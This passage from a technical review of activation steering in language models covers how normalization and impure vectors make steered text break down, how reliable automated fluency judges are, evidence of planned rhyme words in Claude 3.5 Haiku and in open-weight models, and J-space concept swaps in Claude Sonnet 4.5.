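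The toy model also predicts that the concept will keep becoming more common as we raise the strength. In the experiments, its frequency peaks and then declines, and normalization helps explain the difference.

### How normalization weakens the context

A typical language model normalizes the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size, before each attention and MLP step and again before computing the final scores. The layers therefore respond mainly to the direction of the stream and hardly at all to its length. If someone adds a long vector, the rescaling shrinks everything that was there before.

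Suppose the stream at one token is (3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5, and the injected vector is (0, 0, 5). The two are orthogonal, meaning that neither has any component along the other. Their sum, (3, 4, 5), has a length of about 7.07. After rescaling, the original part is 5/7.07, or 71%, of the size it would have had without the injection. If the injected vector is four times as long as the original, (0, 0, 20), the sum has a length of about 20.6 and the original part drops to 24%. In general, when the injected vector is r times as long as the stream,

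remaining share of the original = 1/√(1 + r²)

Xenos and colleagues set their strengths as a fraction of each token's activation length, which is r. Their method worked best at an r between 0.5 and 0.8 for most AxBench concepts. If the vector were orthogonal to the stream, 78% to 89% of the original would remain. These strengths therefore leave most of the information about the sentence in place.

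At the other extreme, the injected vector v swamps the stream. As the strength a grows,

(h + a·v) / |h + a·v| → v / |v|

The right-hand side doesn't contain h, so the next layer receives nearly the same input at every position, regardless of the text. Later layers can do little to change this, because their outputs are roughly the usual size and are added to a residual stream whose norm is now much larger. A model in this state should tend to write the same thing over and over. Claude 3 Sonnet did this when Templeton and colleagues clamped features at around 100 times their maximum activation.

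This could also be why the concept disappears at high strength. The layers that turn the concept vector into a suitable word learned to use it together with information about the sentence. Without that information, the vector may not lead the model to write "bridge" rather than a fragment of a word or a comma.

The number of altered positions also matters. Turner and colleagues added an anger vector to GPT-2-XL that was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream, which would leave only about 10% of the original if the two were orthogonal. The model still wrote readable sentences, but they injected the vector only at the first few tokens of the prompt, so the model could use unaltered activations everywhere else.

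### What else causes breakdown

The damage an added vector does to coherence seems to depend on its direction as well as its length. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell earlier and more steeply when they amplified a persona by adding its vector than when they suppressed it by subtracting the vector, although both shrink the original stream by a similar amount. They attribute the difference to strong personas lying outside the model's usual range of behaviour, whereas suppressing one moves the model towards ordinary neutral replies. Turner and colleagues' random vector was as long as the anger vector but left text about as coherent as normal.

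Another possible cause is that the vector contains more than the concept, so injecting it also amplifies unrelated topic, style and noise. Izawa and colleagues looked for a cleaner place to intervene than the residual stream, where these are mixed with the concept. An attention step consists of many parallel units called heads, and in each of the two models they studied, they found three heads in a single layer that contributed most to the personas. Steering only these heads produced the personas with much less loss of coherence than steering the whole stream. They compared the methods by plotting persona strength against coherence, so a weaker persona alone can't explain the improvement. But steering the heads might have produced the same persona with a smaller total change to the stream, in which case the length explanation would also predict the improvement.

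Xenos and colleagues tested the effect of impurities more directly. They built vectors for ten AxBench concepts from examples, about 90% of which came from one cluster of topics. An unfiltered vector's overall score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, while a filtered vector's fell by 12%. They scaled all the vectors to the same length before setting the strength, so the difference comes from what the vectors contained.

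Two other results fit this explanation. Bas and Novak found that, for a "vegan" persona, vectors built from more examples could be injected at a higher strength before quality collapsed, perhaps because averaging over more text removes more noise. In two of the three models Zeng and colleagues tested, vectors derived from images damaged fluency more at middle strengths than vectors derived from text did.

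If unusual activations cause text to break down, methods that keep activations within their usual range should produce fluent text even at their strongest settings. Angular Steering, for example, rotates the activation within a plane, which leaves its length unchanged. SEA (spectral editing of activations) keeps directions associated with the desired behaviour and removes those associated with its opposite. Linear-AcT moves activations towards the values they take on real text about the concept.

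Xenos and colleagues compared the methods on short writing tasks, such as a story about sorting laundry, with an emotion as the injected concept. For each method, they looked for the strongest emotion it could produce while keeping fluency and relevance above a minimum. The table shows how much more emotion a judge found in the steered text than in unsteered text, averaged over three models.

| Method | Minimum quality of 75 out of 100 | Minimum quality of 90 out of 100 |
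|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | +274% | +180% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | +340% | +276% |
| Linear-AcT | +161% | +158% |
| Angular Steering | +13% | +13% |
| SEA | +6% | +6% |

The three methods that don't simply add a vector lost almost nothing when the standard became stricter. For Angular Steering and SEA, this is weak evidence about breakdown, because they barely changed the emotion, and text with little injected content is unlikely to break down. Linear-AcT provides better evidence, because it more than doubled the emotion score and still met the stricter standard with almost no loss.

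But contrastive covariance steering, which does add a vector, produced much more emotion than Linear-AcT even at the stricter standard. Staying within the usual range seems to protect fluency, but using a cleaner vector also helps produce fluent text with a lot of the concept in it.

Text can also break down gradually over a conversation while the strength stays constant. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with each method. With contrastive activation addition, about half the replies contained the concept at both the start and the end of the conversations, but the share that were at least somewhat fluent fell from 65% to 13% as the model got stuck repeating itself. With contrastive covariance steering, that share fell only from 98% to 83%. Since the strength did not change, the growing conversation must have contributed. The context came to include the model's earlier replies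 and the altered activations stored for them, and repetitive context makes further repetition more likely. Preceding text can therefore either help the model resist an injection or make the breakdown worse.

Nor does breakdown always look like repetition. At high strength, Claude Opus 4.1 could lose its sense of identity before its text became garbled.

### How far to trust the scores

Most of these numbers come from automated judges, and the fluency scores are the least reliable. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 of their texts on the AxBench scale and compared the ratings with their automated judge's. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.55 for both concept and relevance but only 0.19 for fluency. The judge was stricter on fluency, giving 175 texts a 1, while people gave 228 texts the top score of 2.

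Xenos and colleagues argue that the low correlation mostly reflects this difference in standards, since ratings that cluster at the maximum can't correlate strongly with anything. People and the judge also ranked the five methods in the same order. This is a fair defence of the rankings, but small differences in fluency scores are less reliable because the judge often marked down text that people found readable. The study also can't show how well the judge recognises severe breakdown, because the texts came from each method's best settings and few were badly broken.

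Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Most texts had only one rater, and where there were several, they gave the same concept mark only 55% of the time. AxBench reserves the top concept mark for "more natural integration", and raters kept penalising concepts that were out of place in the reply. Xenos and colleagues therefore told them to judge only how the concept fitted into the sentences and to ignore whether it suited the request. This makes sense for comparing steering methods, but the marks then don't distinguish text that accommodates the concept sensibly from text that is grammatical but absurd.

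Studies also define their scores differently. Izawa and colleagues count the absence of hallucinations as part of coherence, so a model steered to make things up can score lower even when its prose is clear. Bas and Novak's coherence score combines fluency with logical consistency, and they warn that their judge may score a caricature of a trait higher than a subtle version. Their 49.3 and the three quarters that Zeng and colleagues report therefore measure different things. Zeng and colleagues checked their judge against people and found fairly good agreement, but only on which text showed more of the concept, not on fluency.

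Izawa and colleagues found that the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text, which can be computed without a judge, did not reliably track coherence. One likely reason is that a model easily predicts the next word of a loop, so repetitive nonsense can have low perplexity. Perplexity can also be high for a good sentence that mentions a bridge where nobody would expect one.

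## Injecting a planned rhyme word into verse

Rhyming verse is easier to score than a recipe or a story because researchers can check rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary instead of a judge. Verse also restricts where a word can go. An injected "bridge" can appear in a recipe wherever a noun fits, but the last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the end of the first line, make sense and complete the sentence. Researchers can inject a word just before the model starts the second line, then see where it appears and whether the words before it suit it.

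### Blurting a word out and composing toward it

Most of these experiments alter the activations at one token, often the newline that ends the first line. The model computes the first word of the second line directly from the newline's residual stream, so it may write the injected word immediately. The injection can affect later words only if attention copies it forward or if it has changed the words already written.

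Suppose researchers inject "green" after a line about rain. The model might begin the next line with "Green" and continue smoothly from there, or it might lead up to the word, as in "And all the world is wet and green." Both lines accommodate the injected word, but only the second suggests that the model represented it several tokens before writing it, which would make the newline a planning position.

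Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word some tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but this isn't backward planning because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was. Similarly, a line of verse can end on an injected word without any earlier word changing to prepare for it.

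As with "bridge" in the bread recipe, the same push raises a word's probability more when the word already fits, so backward planning makes the ending much easier to reach. To illustrate with invented numbers, a push of 3 nats raises "green" from 5% to 51% after "the world is wet and", but only from 0.001% to 0.02% after a line that makes it almost impossible.

### Rabbit, habit and green in Claude 3.5 Haiku

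The best-known experiment, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They then traced which features had contributed to the word. They expected the model to improvise, with rhyme and meaning combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model did not plan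 ahead.

Much of the computation took place at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidates then influenced the last word of the second line. The researchers traced these steps in a simplified copy of the model, so they tested their findings by changing features in the real one.

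When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line drops the word "like" and the comparison it introduced. Lindsey and colleagues also traced "like" in the original line and found that the "rabbit" features promoted it through other features that are active before phrases such as "like a". This is good evidence of backward planning, because a hungry person can be compared to a rabbit but not to a habit.

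They next suppressed both candidate rhyme words and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This ordinary feature responds to the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. The model now wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", although it no longer rhymed. They also tried the intervention at other tokens of the prompt, one at a time, but it changed the final word only when applied at the newline.

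Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the injected word. These are the successes they print:

| First line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, ending in "light" | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." | "Upon the meadow's verdant green." |
| Rain, ending in "fall" | "Soft and slow like a timid hare." | "And all the world is wet and green." |
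| Boxes of books, ending in "delight" | "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." | "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." |
| A bot, ending in "Claude" | "Who loved to chat like a rabbit." | "who tried to be helpful and green." |

None of the eight lines rhymes with the first line of its couplet. Injecting a word removed the rhyme but left the grammar and topic mostly intact. This may be because the rhyming sound affects the line by activating candidate words at the newline, as it does in the carrot couplet's circuit, and an injected candidate skips that step. Nothing later in these lines corrected the missing rhyme.

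The lines differ in how well they prepare for their last word. "Verdant" leads naturally to "green", and pages that hop and bounce suggest a rabbit. But being helpful doesn't suggest "green", and chatting doesn't suggest a rabbit. Three of the four "green" lines end in an adjective followed by "and green", and three of the four "rabbit" lines use a simile. Almost any adjective can follow "and", and almost any animal can follow "like a", so these phrases can fit the injected word without much preparation. The model may have used them for that reason, but they could also appear by chance.

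It is slightly surprising that the model wrote "hare", since the researchers injected "rabbit". This suggests that the feature represented the idea of the animal as well as the word, and that the model could still vary how it expressed that idea.

The 70% figure measures only where the injected word appeared and doesn't show how well the line led up to it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their transcoder lacks features for some planned words, or the model doesn't always plan. They describe their case studies in general as existence proofs, selected from the prompts where their tools worked.

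Anthropic has since repeated the carrot couplet with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It used two other models, one that translates an activation into English and one that turns the English back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the translations show Opus 4.6 planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers then edited the English, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and used the difference between the two activations to steer the model at the line break. According to besthub.dev's *How Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Open the LLM Black Box*, the model wrote "ferocious mouse" instead of "rabbit". This edit changed the whole scene as well as the final word, so it is a less precise test than injecting "green".

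### Changing the rhyme in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so they have tried similar experiments on models with public weights. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed a vector without a transcoder, by subtracting the average activations for lines ending in the old rhyme from those for lines ending in the new one. They added 1.5 times this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it.

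Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce a correct one. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a house of reddish brick with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it toward words that rhyme with "pain", the favoured ending became "sun and rain". This suits a house better than the original ending, so changing the rhyme did not make the verse less coherent in this case.

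Injecting a planned rhyme word is an easier test than injecting "green" into the carrot couplet, which forced the model to give up the rhyme. The vector for a planned rhyme word changes which rhyme the line needs, so the model can satisfy rhyme, grammar and meaning at once.

Maar and colleagues also tried to inject single words, with much weaker results. They gave two models a first line ending in "tight" and steered the second line toward "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so the injection didn't have to work against the rhyme scheme. The intervention still changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models, though the test they document used a single prompt.

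Steering worked at the last word of the first line in all 23 models. At the newline, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The position matters because a vector added at the last word may make the model process "brick" as though it were "pain". The model would then rhyme with "pain" without having planned anything.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the two positions more closely. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activations. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probes did much better at the newline than at the words after it, so the activations at the newline contained information about the rhyme.

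They then tested whether the models relied on that information by using activation patching, which replaces a model's activations at one token with those from a run on a different prompt. Here the other prompt had a first line with a different rhyme. If the model gets the rhyme from the patched token, its second line should switch to the other rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they patched every layer at once, in 100 samples per model and position.

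| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied substantially on the newline. In single-layer patching, the effect moved from the last word to the newline at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information between the two tokens. Consistent with this, steering the model at the newline in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions.

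The other models encoded the rhyme at the newline but still took it from the last word. Finding a rhyme in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model will use it. Lindsey and colleagues' result doesn't depend on that inference, because they changed the features and saw the text change.

Some of the patched lines rhyme but make little sense. One prompt described children laughing in "bliss" and began the next line with "until they all". After a patch from a version ending in "joy", the model completed the line with "became a toy". The result rhymes with "joy", which was not in the prompt, and its grammar is nearly right.

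### Whether the line leads up to its ending

A new ending meets only the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the last word, hid the first line, and asked the model to supply the missing word. The model had no first line to rhyme with, so any tendency to produce the right rhyme had to come from the rest of the second line.

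All 23 models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the old one, because the wording of the steered lines itself suggested the rhyme word. For example, when steered toward rhymes for "night", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and a reader could guess "light" as the next word without seeing the first line.

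Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3 models. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyming sound by −3 and those for a different sound by 7. About 40% of the resulting lines from the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models had the new rhyme. Without steering, the 14-billion model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Counting near-rhymes that share only a vowel raises the steered figure to as much as 60%.

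A further test compared two versions of the second line, one written under steering and one written normally, each with its last word removed. With steering on, the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the steered line than from the normal one. With steering off, it still ended the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The changed words had apparently done little to prepare for the new ending.

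The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible and, in their main comparison, the steering on. The model could get the new rhyme from the injected features, which may have hidden a modest contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both sources, so their test should detect weaker preparation. But it can't show when the preparation began, because the last three words of "bathed in a golden light" would be enough to pass it.

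Other evidence also suggests much of the preparation happens late in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line throughout the second. These heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets they analysed, but usually affected the next word only toward the end of the line. In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of a line and make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring its rhyming sound forward.

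When Hanna and Ameisen amplified these end-of-line features early in a line, models produced a rhyme more than two words too early. They sometimes kept rhyming instead of forming a sensible sentence, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

The same researchers also looked for backward planning in prose, where the model has no line ending to reach. They had found features in some couplets that promote one specific word before the model writes it, and they injected these features while models continued 100 simple children's stories. The word often appeared, and larger models were more likely to build a phrase around it, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Few outputs were coherent, contained the word and prepared for it, and the result was sensitive to the injection strength. As in the verse results, the model prepared a short phrase rather than a whole sentence.

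### When the injected word opens the line

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to repeat the position test from Claude 3.5 Haiku on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The first prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. As in Haiku, injecting an alternative rhyme word had an effect at only one position. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write the rhyme, and injecting at the newlines had no effect. Random features also had their greatest effect at the final token, though it was far smaller. The result therefore shows where an injected direction most influences the next word, not where the model plans.

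A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model almost nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended each prompt after the poem's third line and steered at that newline, so the model had to write the whole fourth line. Four combinations of model and transcoder produced 8,640 lines, including controls. The table shows each combination's most likely line for one prompt and how many sampled lines began with the injected word.

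| Model | Injected word | Normal line | Line under injection | Lines opening with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, smaller transcoder | around | "Her heart was filled with doubt." | "Around the town, she went about." | 703 of 720 |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger transcoder | can | "Her heart was filled with doubt." | "Can't find her way back to the house." | 366 of 720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | that | "And the sun was shining bright" | "That's where the birds were singing in the tree" | 470 of 540 |
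| Qwen3 0.6B | myself | "And the heart is filled with love" | "I am honored to be here" | 1 of 180 |

Without steering, "around" opened none of the 720 lines in the first setup. With steering, it opened nearly all of them, but the line endings did not change to words that rhyme with it, such as "found". Jacopin gives "Around the beach he soon found out" as a typical result. The line starts with the injected word and ends with the rhyme that the poem already required.

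The model wrote "around" immediately and continued from it while keeping the poem's own rhyme, instead of building the line toward the injected word. A judge scoring the line for fluency and the presence of "around" would still give it high marks, because it is grammatical, makes reasonable sense and rhymes. The steered lines also weren't noticeably more repetitive than normal ones, although in this setup they were shorter, averaging 6.1 words instead of 7.4.

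Many lines can start with function words such as "around" and "that", but "rabbit" is a much less natural opening. "Myself" is also awkward at the start of a line and hardly ever appeared there, though the injection in that setup was so weak that the word's grammar may not be the reason.

Lines that end in "around" itself complicate the rhyme count in the "around" setup. With those lines included, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, which seems to favour planning. When Jacopin excluded them, the count went from 17 to 23, a difference that chance could easily explain.

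Under a stricter count that excluded every line containing "around" anywhere, the number fell from 17 to zero. Jacopin concludes that steering removed rhymes the model would have produced by itself, but that seems too strong. Only 17 of the 720 steered lines lacked "around", so at the normal rate we would expect less than one of them to end in the injected rhyme.

The choice of features is a bigger limitation. Lindsey and colleagues started from a word the model had written and traced it back to features at the newline. Jacopin had no such tools for these transcoders and instead searched for features whose output directions point toward a particular word. That method tends to find features that make the model output the word next.

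These features are also late in the network. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, and Jacopin's "around" feature is in layer 22, so only three later attention steps could carry the injected direction from the newline to other tokens. The "can" feature is in the last layer, and no attention step follows it. Injecting it could influence the end of the line only through the words it caused the model to write, so it could not have revealed a plan at the newline.

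Jacopin's last experiment avoids both problems. It used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin replaced the entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer, with the one from the other poem. This swap doesn't require a transcoder or a choice of feature or injection strength, and it changes the early layers as well as the late ones.

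With the patch, the model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it. That difference is not statistically significant, and the test was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines. The two poems' activations at the newline differed, so the token contained some information about the third line's last word, but the model hardly used it for the rhyme.

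This result is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not keep its rhyme plan at the newline. It is weaker evidence on whether the model has a plan at all, because the patch left the last word of the third line untouched, and Ma and Rui found that nearly all their models continued to take the rhyme from that word. The experiment covers only Gemma 2 2B because Llama 3.2 1B did not rhyme reliably enough on these poems.

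### Scale, hidden plans or improvisation

Jacopin offers three explanations for the contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku and treats the results as limiting Lindsey and colleagues' finding rather than refuting it.

Scale is the most obvious difference between Haiku and the models in these tests, but it can't be the whole explanation. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger. Scale does seem to help, since single-word steering worked better in Gemma 3 27B than in Gemma 2 9B, and Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger Qwen3 models. Yet Llama 3.1 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, and patching its newline changed only 2% of rhymes. Architecture or training must also affect where a model stores the rhyme, but nobody yet knows which difference is responsible.

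The plans may also exist in a form that the tools can't detect. This could plausibly explain the transcoder results, since even with a far larger transcoder, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only half of their poems. It doesn't explain the patching results, because patching copies everything at the token, whether or not anyone can interpret it. A hidden plan would have to be somewhere other than the newline, or spread over several tokens so that the unpatched ones could outweigh the patched one.

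The remaining explanation is improvisation, in which the model chooses the rhyme only when it has to write it. Jacopin calls this an inference from failing to find a plan. The strictest form of improvisation fits poorly with Maar and colleagues' finding that even models with one billion parameters write lines that help predict the missing rhyme.

A compromise seems more likely for most of the open models. They start the second line with little planning for its ending, and retrieve the rhyme from the first line when the ending is near. They then choose a short phrase that leads to a suitable word. A model that works this way can still get from an unwanted "Around" to a proper rhyme, because it has not yet chosen an ending.

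Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to fit the earlier words of a line to its planned ending. The evidence is that "like a starving rabbit" changed to "a powerful habit", and that a few rewritten lines suit their injected endings. Lindsey and colleagues don't report testing whether another reader or model can guess "green" from the rest of the lines that end in it. If they guessed it more often from those lines than from the originals, the difference would show how much the injection had shaped the words before it.

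## Swapping one concept for another across different tasks

In the verse experiments, researchers kept the task the same and varied the injected word and the token where they added it. In other experiments, researchers make the same change to a model's activations across several tasks. If the change alters the model's answer on one task but not another, the two tasks probably draw on different parts of what the model has computed about the text.

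Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of these experiments at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and describe them in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their main method replaces one concept with another instead of just adding one. This requires a direction for each word, which they get from a tool called the Jacobian lens.

### How the Jacobian lens finds a direction for each word

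If we change the residual stream at one token in a middle layer, the final layer's residual stream also changes, at that token and at later ones. When the first change is small, the second is roughly proportional to it. A Jacobian is the table of these proportions, listing how much each number in the final stream changes per unit of change in each number in the earlier one.

The proportions differ from text to text. After "The capital of France is", for example, a nudge toward "France" might mostly promote "Paris". To find what a nudge does in general, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, and over every pairing of a token t with itself or a later token t′:

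J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Effects that belong to one passage mostly cancel out. What remains is the tendency of an activation to make the model say a particular word, now or later. To read an activation h, they apply J and then convert the result to word probabilities as the model does after its last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here "norm" is the usual rescaling, and W is the model's own table that converts the final stream into a score for each token. Each row of W·J, called a J-lens vector, is the direction for one token. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and reads a middle layer as though it were the last one.

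With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so with enough J-lens vectors we could build any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations we can build from only a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, without negative amounts. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such combination, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

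In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. In the last few, it shows the token the model is about to write. The swaps below mainly concern the layers in between.

### How a swap works

To exchange France for China, the researchers first work out how much of each J-lens vector the stream contains:

h = a·v_France + b·v_China + rest

They then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest alone:

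h′ = b·v_France + a·v_China + rest

As an invented example, let v_France be (1, 0, 0), v_China be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the stream be (5, 0, −2). The stream contains 5 units of France and none of China. The swap replaces the 5 units of France with 5 units of China, which changes the stream to (3, 4, −2).

A swap removes the old concept as well as adding the new one, so the new concept has less competition than in an ordinary injection. Because the two vectors here are equally long, the residual stream also keeps its length, and normalization doesn't shrink the rest of its contents.

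The size of the change depends on a − b. If the stream contains little of either concept, swapping them does almost nothing. A double-strength swap makes the same change twice, which would take the example to (1, 8, −2).

### From Spanish to French

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens and compared the answers.

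| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

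For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model had relied on the swapped label, the French sentence would have matched its surroundings and the model should have answered no.

Across eight passages, answers to questions about the language followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. A concept can be present in the activations without determining what the model writes, as with the rhymes that most open models encode at the newline.

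One weakness of this experiment is that the swap didn't change the passage's tokens, so the model could still identify the language from them. This was also true when the model answered "Victor Hugo", but continuing a passage probably depends much more on its exact words than naming an author does.

A similar experiment with line lengths avoids this problem because the swap covered every token. When a text has lines of a fixed width, the model can break its own lines at about the right place, which requires some kind of character count. Gurnee and colleagues swapped numbers in the forties for the corresponding numbers in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65 when they asked how long the lines were, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of that number. But when the model continued the passage, the swap didn't change where it broke the line. The same pattern held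 across 11 passages. During continuation, the lens showed almost no numbers, so the count that controls the line break seems to be stored in some other form.

There is more direct evidence that models represent a property of a text separately from the word for that property. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also built a measure of whether code was Python from activations with the J-space component removed. The instruction barely changed this measure, but real Python code changed it a lot. A swap in the J-space may likewise change the label "Spanish" while leaving the model's other information about the Spanish text intact.

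### From France to China

In another experiment, the prompts named France explicitly, and each required a different fact about it, as in "The capital of France is" and "Most people in France speak". The researchers applied the same France-to-China swap to each prompt, at every token and across a band of middle layers. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency.

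The prompt still contained the word "France" each time, so the altered activations outweighed the visible text. "China" would have been a wrong answer to all four questions, so an injection that merely made that word more likely could not have produced these answers. Later layers must have used the new country to look up each answer.

France is a favourable example. The full test covered four kinds of concept, with four questions about each and 12 swaps per question. A swap succeeded if the answer for the new concept became the model's most likely output. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words in none of 48. Swaps between months sometimes worked, and swaps between animals rarely did. Overall, 76 of the 192 swaps (40%) succeeded, and doubling the strength raised this to 101 (53%).

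When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the new answer was often further down its ranking. The text therefore stayed sensible, but the swap was too weak to change the top answer. Swaps worked best for concepts already strongly present in the lens, partly because exchanging two small amounts changes little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

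An arithmetic problem supports the idea that numbers enter the J-space only in some roles. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 has to compute 21 and then 42 to reach 49. When the researchers swapped 42 for 63, the model became much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it became much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17, which appear in the prompt, had essentially no effect. This is only one problem, but it fits the failure with number words, which the prompt also supplied.

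### Which part of the representation matters

The same method can test a concept that appears nowhere in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the question about the animal that spins webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the hidden step produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. (They also swapped a planned rhyme, "fight" for "light", and the end of the line changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".)

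Swapping the hidden step, "spider", took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, "eight". This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "eight". If the swap instead changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector already contained some "eight", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Other directions for the same concept might work equally well, so these results don't establish that the J-space is special. To check, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens and split each one into its J-space component and the remainder. In one test, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap counted as successful if the new item reached the model's top five answers. In the other test, the model answered two-step questions, and a swap counted only if the new answer ranked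 first.

| Vectors used for the swap | Naming the chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of a concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Non-J-space component | 5% | 28% |
| Non-J-space component, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, all the changes were the same size, and the J-space component normally made up only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. This component therefore produced nearly all of the vector's effect. The last row of the table indicates that even the rest of the vector acted mostly by bringing the concept back into the J-space in later layers.

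This is also relevant to ordinary injections, since researchers often build their vectors similarly. Most of a vector built this way may do little to make the concept available for an answer but still disturb the rest of the stream. That would fit the finding that filtered vectors damage text less, although these two tests didn't measure fluency.

### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Without that exception, the model might have failed simply because it could no longer output the answer.

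| Nearly unaffected | Severely impaired |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | Two-step questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarizing and translating |
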